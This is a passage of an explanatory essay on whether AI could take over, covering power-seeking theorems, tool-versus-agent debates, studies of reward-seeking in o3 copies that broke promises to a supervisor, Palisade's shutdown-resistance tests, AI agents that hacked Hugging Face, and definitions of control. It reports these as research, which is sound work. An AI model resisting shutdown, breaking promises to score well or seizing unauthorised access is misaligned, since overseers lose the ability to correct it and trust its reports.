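The general proof relies on symmetry. If a reward function makes shutdown the best ending, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for an alternative makes that alternative the best ending. So every reward function that favours shutdown has at least one rearrangement that favours staying on, and having more alternatives increases the share of rearrangements that do. Turner and colleagues use this to prove that, in many such worlds, most reward functions make avoiding shutdown optimal for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward.

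It isn't true by definition that optimal policies seek power. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses between two routes. The first can lead to any of three endings, while the second leads to only two of them but reaches those two more directly. The first route gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3), yet it is the better choice for only a third of the reward functions. For the rest, the second route is better because it is more direct.

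The theorems support Russell against one of Zador's objections. Zador had compared the killer coffee robot to someone who solves X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, a correct but strange solution. The theorems imply that avoiding shutdown, at least, is not a strange solution, but they don't extend this to killing people. Power here means having options, and Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand formally when an agent that seeks power will disempower others.

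The theorems also don't refute LeCun's reply, because they count reward functions regardless of which ones people choose. Reward functions with a large enough penalty for disabling the switch are in the minority, but designers can deliberately choose one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

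Trained systems differ from optimal policies too. An optimal policy is whichever one would score highest, even if nobody could ever find it. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where some policy picks the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. Training finds a policy that did well in the situations covered during training. If none of them involved an off-switch, the system may never have learned that disabling one would raise its score, and if developers penalised tampering, it may have learned not to try.

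Turner and colleagues warn that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power, although they expect the main conclusions to apply more widely. Developers keep training systems to score higher, which could bring the systems closer to optimal policies in some respects. Experiments are needed to show whether these systems pursue goals across changing situations at all.

### Capability and power

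A system with a reason to seek power would still need a way to get it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the word "intelligence" makes this requirement easy to overlook. In *AI as Normal Technology* (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), they split intelligence into capability and power, and use the distinction to deny that "superintelligent" AI would make human labour superfluous. For example, an economist may understand inflation better than anyone at the central bank, but only the bank can set its interest rate. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of people's work to consist of controlling AI.

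In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes the same problem. He had defined intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as achieving goals across many domains, and someone asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. The objection also applies to instrumental intelligence, unless we compare agents that start from the same position. A grandmaster who begins without a queen may lose to a good amateur but is still the better player. Similarly, a very capable AI might lose to less capable people who control the power stations, the courts and the army.

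In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain why they expect people to keep those advantages. AI does good or harm when people deploy it. Products, users' habits, company rules and laws come between a new capability and its effects on society, and these can change very slowly. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the mid-twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks. Many of the limits on AI's power are outside the systems, so an AI could not remove them just by improving its own design.

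They write that the limits "are (and should be) external", which again mixes a prediction with a recommendation. They acknowledge that their view is as much a recommendation as a prediction.

The two also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If the second prediction holds, an AI would find it harder to gain power by persuading people. But human fraudsters already succeed fairly often, and a system no more persuasive than they are could hold a million conversations at once.

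Narayanan now states the main exception to his and Kapoor's view more prominently. In their 2025 guide, they said their argument held even if AI systems began to improve themselves, but conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote in Seoul, Narayanan argued that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that build better ones still. He takes this possibility seriously but says he isn't very worried about it, and argues that no lab milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

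Narayanan may be right about jobs and still be wrong about takeover. Slow adoption protects workers because an employer has to reorganise before replacing anyone, but a system that broke into computers wouldn't have to wait for employers to adopt it. Narayanan discussed his view in October on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

### How AI could gain power anyway

An AI may be able to gain more power than institutions choose to give it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, such as money. Some capabilities lead to this kind of power quite directly. Someone good at finding software flaws can enter computers without permission, and someone good at trading can earn money to hire other people. The AI agents that hacked Hugging Face gained access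 that the company had not given them. So limits outside an AI system protect people only if someone can enforce them when the system is trying to get around them.

In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that gains in intelligence may not always translate directly into gains in power, because the world is complicated and progress can run into bottlenecks. But they deny that these bottlenecks will stop AI near the human level. *The Power of Intelligence* examines the common assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded. An AI wouldn't need unbounded power to take over, only more power than the people trying to stop it. But showing that AI can exceed human abilities doesn't establish that it could take over, because people start with nearly all the resources.

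Another critical essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from saying that AI's effects arrive gradually to concluding that AI is like earlier technologies. The effects may be gradual only at first. The objection is fair, but gradual effects would give institutions time to notice a problem. How much that time helps depends on whether they use it to keep power or to give it away.

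People might give control away for ordinary commercial reasons. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to take over most of the decision-making of a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook. The writer asks what role human brains would have left, but worries about having misunderstood the view. A chief executive who nearly always follows an AI's advice still has the legal authority to ignore it. But if rivals do better by following theirs, ignoring it puts the company at a disadvantage, and after some years nobody there may know enough to overrule it. AI could then end up dominant without having sought power, a process that researchers call gradual disempowerment.

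In a November 2026 discussion, the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed mainly about how soon AI might become more competent than any human expert. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that achieves this before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that they also differed over how well people would be treated by AIs that far outnumber and outthink them, and whether it matters that current AIs mostly seem nice. In the future they discussed, people might depend more on the goals of AI systems than on their own institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather ask how to prevent that dependence.

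AI can gain power without people losing any. Bales treats AI gaining power and humans losing power as separate claims, and says that the second would need further argument. For example, an AI that earns money by inventing a useful drug can leave everyone richer. But an AI that gains the power to keep running against people's wishes takes away their power to stop it.

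## Deciding whether a system is a tool or an agent

A system has a reason to seek power only if power would help it achieve something. People who call AI a tool say that it isn't trying to achieve anything, because all the goals belong to its designers and users. Their dispute with people who call it an agent is partly about wording. The risk of takeover depends on how a system behaves when circumstances change, and researchers can test that whatever they call the system.

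### The case for the tool view

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has said that "AI is not a tool, it is an agent", because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan (2025) disagrees in *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute. Margaryan argues that an agent must be able to act with forethought and intention, regulate its own conduct and reflect on itself, and that current machines can't do these things. Margaryan also rejects the idea of AI as a collaborator, arguing that real collaboration needs partners who can both bear responsibility.

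The best argument for the tool view concerns responsibility. Suppose an insurer's AI system wrongly refuses a thousand claims. People at the insurer bought the system, set its targets, and decided that no employee would check its decisions. If the company blames the AI, it hides those choices. Margaryan cites the philosopher Thomas Fuchs's point that when people seem to hand agency to machines, they really hand it to whoever designs and controls those machines.

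Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, argues similarly in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that talk of autonomous machines lets people escape responsibility. A summary of an earlier version, the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper?* (2024), lists three fallacies behind fears of human extinction, one of which is attributing human-like goals and a desire for self-preservation to machines. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds the political objection that crediting AI with agency and momentum makes its present course look inevitable.

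There is some evidence that writers on existential risk do picture AI as human-like. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found that this picture prevailed. Many of the papers tied the loss of control to AI becoming conscious, self-aware or something similar. One assumed that AI would develop motivations once it became aware of its own mortality. But the reviewers searched only two academic databases, in September 2024, and acknowledge that most of the debate takes place outside peer-reviewed journals. Their criticism also doesn't apply to arguments like Russell's, since his coffee robot isn't aware of anything.

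The behaviour of language models seemed to support the tool view as well. *AGI isn't just a technology*, an online essay from the early days of chatbots, argues against that view. One reader objected that models "react to stimuli, then go silent again", and that alignment theorists had never predicted such a large gap between intelligence and agency. This was a fair point, because a chatbot could explain how to run a company without showing any sign of wanting to run one.

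### What design leaves open

The argument about responsibility doesn't require AI to be a tool. Employers often have to pay for harm their employees do at work, and dog owners for bites, although employees and dogs have goals of their own. Mueller can therefore be right that companies must answer for their AI systems even if some of them are agents. A company that released a system without checking what goals it would pursue would bear more responsibility.

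If forethought and self-regulation in Margaryan's definition are things that a system does, AI agents already have some of both. A coding agent, which writes and runs software, makes a plan before it starts, compares the results with the plan and corrects its mistakes. If forethought and self-regulation instead require an inner life, machines may well lack them. But then the definition has the same limitation as Searle's claim that computers have no intelligence, because it doesn't predict any difference in what the machines do.

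A system can also pursue a goal that its designers did not choose, even when they chose the reward used to train it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls a well-known example. Researchers trained a program to play a video game and rewarded it for collecting a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program ran past it to the right-hand end.

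The program still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies as skilfully as before, but it was heading to the wrong place. This makes it different from a simply faulty tool, such as a hammer with a loose head, which is bad at hitting anything. An observer would have predicted the program's behaviour correctly by supposing that it was trying to reach the right-hand end, but not by relying on its designers' purposes.

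### Whether people will keep AI as a tool

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers could avoid much of the danger by building "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which finds the best route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. A much more capable system could likewise recommend a plan and explain it so that people could decide whether to carry it out.

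The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 with *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that people want agents because a system that acts is worth more than one that waits for approval, especially where speed matters, as in share trading. He also argued that a system learns better if it can choose its own experiments and decide how to use its computing power. *AGI isn't just a technology* adds that a system must set its own subgoals to solve hard problems, and that one such subgoal might be to stop people interfering.

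Gwern was right about the demand for AI agents. Another reader of that essay points out that people were already connecting OpenAI's models to a command line in June 2020, and companies now sell AI agents. But customers who want a system that will act, finish the job and stop don't necessarily want one with aims of its own. Commercial pressure explains why developers build AI agents, but we need other evidence to tell whether these are also agents in the philosophical sense.

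Yoshua Bengio and colleagues revived the idea of building AI as a tool in 2025 with a proposal called Scientist AI. They would train a system to explain the world and answer questions with probabilities, but not to act. It could also monitor AI agents made by others. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm, and a program would block the action if that chance was above a set limit.

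The limit would have to be very low for long tasks. Suppose it is 1 in 10,000 and an agent takes 10,000 actions, each with a risk just under the limit. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious harm is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. With a limit of 1 in 100 million, the chance would be about 0.01%, but the guard would have to estimate risks that small accurately. Gwern's argument also applies here, because a company that leaves out the guard gets a faster agent that refuses less often.

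### Tests that do not depend on the label

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test based on prediction. He said we can predict what something will do by using physics, by assuming that it will work as designed, or by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and will act sensibly on them. He called the third method the intentional stance. Dennett thought that if this stance reliably predicts behaviour that we couldn't otherwise predict in practice, the system has goals in the only sense that matters.

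We hardly need the intentional stance to understand a thermostat. Saying "it wants the room to be at 20 degrees" adds nothing to "it turns the heating on below 20 degrees". The stance is a great help with a chess program. Nobody can work out the program's next move from its circuits, but a strong player can often guess the move by assuming that the program wants to win.

This test is easy to pass. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly attributes motivations to AI systems to predict their decisions, without making any claim about their internal mechanisms. One of its examples of a motivation is that code should have a closing bracket after an opening one. A model with thousands of motivations like that could be quite predictable and still have no long-term goal.

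In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere define agents causally. Roughly, an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. They draw a diagram with some variables for what happens and others for the rules that govern it. They then ask whether changing the rules that link actions to results would change the rule by which the system chooses its actions.

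We can try this on three systems:

- **A thermostat.** Suppose someone rewires it so that its switch turns on a cooler instead of a heater. In a cold room it will turn the cooler on and leave it on as the room gets colder. It fails the test. The engineer who designed it would pass, since an engineer who knew about the wiring would have reversed the switch.
- **A chess engine.** Suppose knights can now move like queens, and someone updates the rules in the engine's program. An engine that searches ahead will start attacking with its knights from across the board, although nobody has told it to. It passes, but only within the game. If checkmate also cut off the building's electricity, the engine would give checkmate anyway, because its calculations include nothing outside the board.
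- **A coding agent.** Suppose its task is to make some software pass a set of tests, and the command it normally uses to install a component has stopped working. It will typically read the error message and look for another way. It passes across a much wider range of changes than the chess engine, since it can deal with files, websites and other programs.

The coding agent's success still doesn't show what it is aiming for. The goal might be working software, passing the tests, or whatever the user seems to want, and all three normally call for the same actions. To find out, we would need a case where they call for different actions, such as software that passes the tests but doesn't work. An agent aiming for working software will keep fixing it instead of stopping, as an agent aiming only to pass the tests will.

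A system can be an agent with respect to one outcome and one range of changes but not others, so asking only whether it is an agent is too crude. The chess engine is an excellent agent within a game of chess but not outside it. A takeover would require a system that keeps adapting when people try to stop it and still aims at much the same outcome weeks later.

Some researchers treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed measuring it by how much better we can predict a system's choices if we assume it pursues a given goal than if we assume it chooses at random. Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between two actions, only one of which serves the goal. If it always picks that action, assuming the goal improves our predictions by one bit per choice. If it does so 90% of the time, the improvement is 0.53 bits, and if it does so half the time,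 zero. A thermostat that always switches correctly scores the full bit even though it fails the causal test, so a high score in familiar conditions doesn't show that a system would adapt to new ones.

Tom Everitt and colleagues asked in 2025 whether language models fully use the abilities they have. They gave models tasks such as building towers from blocks, separately tested the skills those tasks require, and worked out how well each model should do if it fully applied those skills to the goal. Most of the leading models did worse than that. This suggests that a model can have the skills to reach a goal without being persistent enough to make full use of them.

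### Whether AI failures look like a wrong goal

If an AI system does something that nobody wanted, it may be steadily pursuing the wrong goal, or it may simply be erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of each there is in the mistakes of current models. They gave a model the same question many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

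Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0% if the model always makes the same mistake and 100% if all its errors are inconsistent.

Suppose a question has four possible answers, A to D, and A is right. A model answers it ten times. In one version of the measure that Hägele and colleagues used, each answer becomes a list of four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for each of the others. The error is the squared distance from the right answer, which is 2 for any wrong answer. Bias² is the squared distance between the right answer and the average of the ten answers, and variance is the average squared distance between each answer and that average.

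| Ten answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| A once, B, C and D three times each | 1.08 | 0.72 | 1.8 | 40% |
| A seven times, B, C and D once each | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.6 | 80% |
| B four times, C and D three times each | 1.34 | 0.66 | 2 | 33% |

The model in the top row behaves as if it were aiming at B. The second model's answers are scattered, and the third usually answers correctly but makes random errors. The last model never chooses A.

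Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, real software problems, and questions about topics such as self-preservation. They generally collected at least 30 answers per question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they took three answers with each of ten different sets of worked examples.

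The researchers' clearest finding was that incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions need longer reasoning, so difficulty could have explained this. To check, they compared answers to the same science question after more reasoning than usual and after less. The longer attempts were about as accurate but considerably more incoherent. They found the same for software problems when they compared attempts with more and fewer actions.

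Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were equally or less coherent, although the researchers describe this trend as noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models got closer to the target, but their bias fell faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

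Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a bad goal. That would make takeover less likely, because takeover would probably require a long series of well-coordinated actions. Their results are also the best experimental evidence for doubting that greater ability automatically makes a system a better agent.

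But a model can make a consistent mistake without having a wrong goal. If it gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question ten times, it has probably learned something false about chemistry. Unpredictable mistakes don't rule out a goal either, since a chess player who blunders unpredictably is still trying to win. The last row of the table shows another difficulty. A model that deliberately avoided the right answer and varied its wrong ones would have an incoherence of 33%, less than the honestly confused model above it but far from zero.

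Because incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, it can also rise when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and variance from 0.5 to 0.3, incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, even though the model has become less erratic. To judge whether a model could carry out a long plan, we need to know how often it fails as well as how incoherent it is.

Hägele and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that incoherence should be expected, because systems that optimise one fixed objective make up a vanishingly small share of all possible systems. This has the same weakness as the argument that AI will be hostile because few possible goals are good for people, since developers don't pick systems at random. The researchers themselves say that making a model act as an optimiser would take considerable effort, and companies that sell AI agents are making that effort.

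They also found that averaging o4-mini's answers over groups of up to 32 attempts reduced variance in proportion to the size of the group and left bias unchanged. An agent usually can't average its actions in the real world, because it can't take them back, but it can compare several plans before acting on one.

The most important limit is in the tasks, whose training objectives Hägele and colleagues believe matched what the developers intended. They worry that if an objective is wrong, its effect on behaviour would come to account for most of the error as models improve. To study that danger, researchers need situations in which a model can score well without doing what the developers intended.

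### Whether training makes models aim at the score

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, created such situations. In reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards whole answers or finished tasks, an automatic grader often scores the model's work. The model might learn to do what the developers intended, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. When both lead to the same behaviour, nobody can tell from that behaviour which one the model learned. The researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

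Their method is close to the causal test, because they change what the model has learned about the results of its actions and see whether it acts differently:

1. They choose two parties, such as the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and two opposite preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code.
2. They generate thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader prefers one option and the leadership prefers the other.
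3. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
4. They give both copies ordinary tasks and measure how often each chooses a given option.

If the copies follow the grader in both cases, they are reward-seeking. The researchers could have put the preferences in the instructions instead, but capable models sometimes recognise a conflict there as a test. The researchers also had to give the two parties opposing preferences. When they changed only one party's preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

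To check the method, they trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version had learned to please.

They then applied it to copies of o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the later copies sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, the results changed much less over training.

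In a more serious test, the model had to choose between finishing a task and keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Copy of o3 | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

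The later copy had broken the promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to. It behaved from the start as though the grader rewarded finishing the task, and it kept its promises once it had learned otherwise. This is worrying because its honesty seems to have depended on what it predicted would score well.

These failures were also quite coherent. If we treat the attempts as repeated answers to one question with two options, and count keeping the promise as right, error-incoherence is the share of attempts in which the model kept it, which is 13% for the later copy. Hägele and colleagues could be right that models make scattered mistakes on hard questions even if Højmark and colleagues are right that models can deviate consistently when the grader rewards something the developers don't want.

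In a further experiment, versions of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests were much more sensitive to the grader than the original model. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results don't show that the released o3 model was equally reward-seeking, because the copies came from a training run that focused on abilities and left out safety training. The researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and say that a model may think about graders when writing code but not in conversation. They also can't rule out that some difference between the sets of documents affected the results.

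The first outside attempt to repeat the finding failed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tested the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have made it reward-seeking, or the method may work less well on that model. This was one person's project for a training course, so it is weak evidence against the o3 result, but it is a good reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has the same effect.

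The difference between models may come from how varied their training was. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to suggest that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. As a rough illustration, suppose each training task doubles the weight of every strategy that succeeds on it. Reward-seeking, or working out what the grader will reward, starts with a weight of 1, and a habit that suits one kind of task starts with a weight of 1,000. After 20 tasks of that kind, both have doubled 20 times, so the habit is still 1,000 times as strong. If the 20 tasks are all of different kinds, each habit has doubled only once, to 2,000, while reward-seeking has doubled 20 times, to more than a million.

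Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) extends this idea with a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, predict that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If that is right, the broad training that makes AI agents useful also makes them more likely to seek reward.

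A defender of the tool view could correctly say that a reward-seeking model does exactly what its developers rewarded, which makes people responsible for the result. But the developers' purposes don't explain its behaviour the way a carpenter's purposes explain what a hammer does, because the developers wanted honesty and got a system that broke promises when it expected that to score better.

A reward-seeker may not be trying to take over. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both a model that wants a high score for its own sake and one that wants it to avoid retraining and protect some other goal. Their measurement can't distinguish the two. The first might be content as long as people keep giving it high scores, although the researchers warn that it could eventually try to seize the scoring process. The second would have a reason to behave well only until people could no longer correct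 it.

### The dispute over shutdown tests

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models had interfered with a shutdown so that they could finish their tasks, sometimes despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. Many people took this as evidence that AI had developed an instinct for self-preservation.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suggested that the models resisted shutdown because they had been told both to complete the tasks and to allow the shutdown, and it was unclear which took priority. When the researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied. Palisade agreed that the wording mattered a great deal, but in later tests it still found some models that resisted after clearer instructions.

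"Self-preservation" is ambiguous in the same way as "dominance". A model might resist shutdown because it values staying on for its own sake, or only because it can't finish a task while it is off. Unclear instructions could also explain the resistance, and each explanation predicts different behaviour. If the instructions were the problem, the resistance should end when they are clear. If the model is trying to finish its task, the resistance should end when the task is done or when someone else will complete it. Only a model that values staying on for its own sake would still resist when it has no task left to finish.

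The results give little support to that last possibility. Palisade suggested that training might have rewarded models more for getting around obstacles than for following instructions, so they would treat a shutdown as another obstacle. This also fits Rajamanoharan and Nanda's results, because a model with a strong habit of finishing tasks might obey a clear order but not a vague one. People often give AI agents vague orders, so a model that allows a shutdown only when the order is clear could still be hard to stop.

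## Saying what control is, who has it and over what

The word "control" came into the takeover debate from several fields, and each uses it differently. A manager who can switch off an AI system may still not control it, because her company may depend on it too heavily for her to dare. Another manager may have no switch but get exactly the work she wants. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about which manager is in control.

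### Four older meanings

In 1948 the mathematician Norbert Wiener used "control" to mean steering a system towards a goal by feedback. A thermostat does this by measuring a room's temperature and turning on the heating if the room is too cold. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the word's meaning in other fields. In the armed forces, control is a commander's authority over what other units do. In management, it is the process of getting staff to carry out a strategy. Psychologists distinguish people's sense that their actions make a difference from the control they really have.

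Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to assign beds. The system checks the wards every hour and keeps them 90% full, as its settings require, so there is control in Wiener's sense. The director has the authority to overrule it, and she feels in charge because she sees the 90% figure every morning. But her strategy was to keep some beds free for emergencies, and the system has been filling those beds with routine patients. The hospital is in control of its AI in the first three senses, but not in the sense of having its strategy carried out, which is the one that matters to emergency patients.

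*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) defines control as one system's ability to influence another so as to bring about the states the first system wants. Chin and colleagues think such definitions leave out something important, because they take the controller's wants for granted and consider only its power over something else. That power may not be enough to meet the controller's needs, just as a farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook will still go hungry.

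### Setting goals and achieving them

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen whatever anyone does. Someone who plans to win the lottery doesn't control the result either, even if she wins, because she couldn't win reliably.

They list four requirements, which they illustrate with a company that delivers parcels:

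- **Setting and resetting goals.** If a road closes, the company has to be able to choose another route or postpone the delivery. A company that can't abandon a failing plan has lost some control.
- **A working control loop.** The company has to find out where its trucks are, decide what to do, act, and then check again. If the tracking data are wrong, good decisions won't help.
- **Requisite variety.** It needs enough different responses for the problems it will meet, such as spare trucks for breakdowns.
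- **Goal alignment.** Its drivers' goals have to support its own wherever the two meet. A driver who steals the parcels is in full control of the truck, but the company has lost control of the delivery.

Control also exists at different levels. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four of its watertight compartments flooded, but the iceberg opened five. Losing control of only four would not have meant losing control of the ship.

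This account is unusual in implying that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Fake evidence is now easy to generate but hard to check. If enough of it reaches a court, the judges may no longer reach reliable verdicts, even though no AI is running the court. Chin and colleagues also cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the language-model services that businesses bought through programming interfaces in 2025. A fault at one of them could stop work at thousands of businesses at once without anyone having taken power.

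This usefully corrects the picture of control as a fixed quantity that passes from people to machines, but the definition is very broad. Missing a train counts as losing control, so someone can truthfully say that AI is already making people lose control without saying anything about takeover. How much loss of control should count is a separate question.

The definition also has trouble with people who have learned to want less. Chin and colleagues let whoever sets a goal judge whether it is plausible. If AI systems ran the world, people who knew they couldn't change this might want only pleasant gardens and good dinners, and they would reliably get what they wanted. Chin and colleagues could reply that these people had lost the ability to set goals about government, which they count as a partial loss of control. That seems right, but anyone who uses the definition to judge takeover then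 has to say which goals people should still be able to set. An obvious candidate is the goal of changing or removing the AI systems.

Chin and colleagues mention an argument that humanity never had control and so has none to lose, and a theory on which outsiders can disturb a society or an economy but never control it. They suspect that the disagreement with the theory is largely about framing. Chalmers's method of barring the disputed word supports them, because without the word "control" both sides can agree that a central bank can't dictate prices and that its interest rates affect them. If control had to be total, nobody would ever have had any, but people would still be much worse off if they could no longer shut down a power station.

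### The law of requisite variety

The third requirement comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. His law of requisite variety (1956) limits what anyone can achieve with a given number of responses.

Suppose an operator wants to keep a needle at zero. One of 12 disturbances pushes it up by a whole number of marks from 0 to 11. The operator sees where it is and presses one of four buttons, which move it down by 0, 3, 6 or 9 marks. If the needle goes up by 7, she presses the third button and it ends at 1. She can always bring it to 0, 1 or 2, so she has reduced 12 possible outcomes to three.

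No other set of four buttons could reduce them to two. With 12 disturbances and four buttons, she must use at least one button for three or more of the disturbances. The law assumes that a given response never turns two different disturbances into the same outcome, so those three must end in three different places. In general,

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

which here is 12 ÷ 4 = 3. To hold the needle at exactly zero she would need 12 buttons.

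The law covers only how many outcomes are possible, not how good they are. If the buttons instead moved the needle down by 0, 1, 2 or 3 marks, she could still limit it to three positions, such as 0, 4 and 8. But if any position above 3 causes an explosion, the original buttons give her control and these don't.

If the law's assumption holds for AI, people couldn't control a superintelligence, because it could do more different things than they could prepare for. Chin and colleagues describe an extreme case in which AIs create more disturbances than any human system can handle. But the assumption fails when one response works against every disturbance. With a single button that returns the needle to zero from anywhere, the operator could deal with all 12 disturbances. An off-switch is a button of this kind, since cutting the power stops a system whatever it was doing wrong. The law therefore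 doesn't show that people must be as versatile as the systems they control. It becomes a serious worry if a system can disable the switch or copy itself elsewhere, or if people can't manage without the system. Switching a system off also doesn't undo the harm it has already done.

Variety includes speed. If a system takes 20,000 actions a day and a team can review 200, the team will see only 1% of what the system does, even if it judges every one of those 200 correctly. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. In 2014 the Swiss air force had aircraft that could respond to an incident, but it operated only in office hours, so when an incident occurred outside those hours it had to call on the French and Italians.

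### One order, obeyed in four ways

A company that wants its drivers to cope with more surprises has to let them make more decisions, including some it will dislike. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy describes a similar difficulty with AI in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He imagines a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does | What it relies on |
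|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway | The literal words |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder | The words and some common sense |
| Aligned | Pulls in at the next rest stop, because the passenger probably needs a toilet | A model of what the passenger intends |
| Delegated | Had already stopped at a gym, without waiting for an order, because exercise would be good for the passenger | Its own view of what is best |

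As the car uses more judgement, it becomes less likely to cause a pile-up by following a careless order, but the passenger decides less. Under "delegated control" the passenger controls nothing, and Yampolskiy says the AI is in control. He concludes that people can have control or safety but not both.

A calculation shows why people often accept the trade. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 orders are mistakes. An obedient system carries out all 50, while a system with judgement refuses 40 of them but also wrongly refuses 19 of the 950 good orders. If obeying a mistaken order does 5 units of harm and refusing a good one does 1, the obedient system does 250 units of harm and the system with judgement does 10 × 5 + 19 = 69. But if one of the 19 was an order to shut down a system that was about to do 10,000 units of harm, obedience would have been far better.

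An AI system that uses judgement about everything except orders to stop can still be dangerous, because in Yampolskiy's example the order that nearly causes the crash is an order to stop. A designer could instead let the passenger decide whether the car stops and let the car decide where, as long as it stops within a minute. This won't remove every conflict, but it gives the passenger a kind of control that she can check.

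Yampolskiy goes further and argues that people can't fully control a superintelligence. Part of his case is logical. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) repeats his example of the order "Disobey my orders", which no system can follow completely. The same is true of a dog or a lift, and the example gives us no reason to expect trouble with the order "Stop". His conclusion also depends on a very high standard, because he says there is no such thing as partial safety where humanity's survival is at stake. But a one-in-a-million chance of disaster is much better than one in ten, although neither is perfect safety. Even if complete control were proved impossible, how much control people can get would remain an open question.

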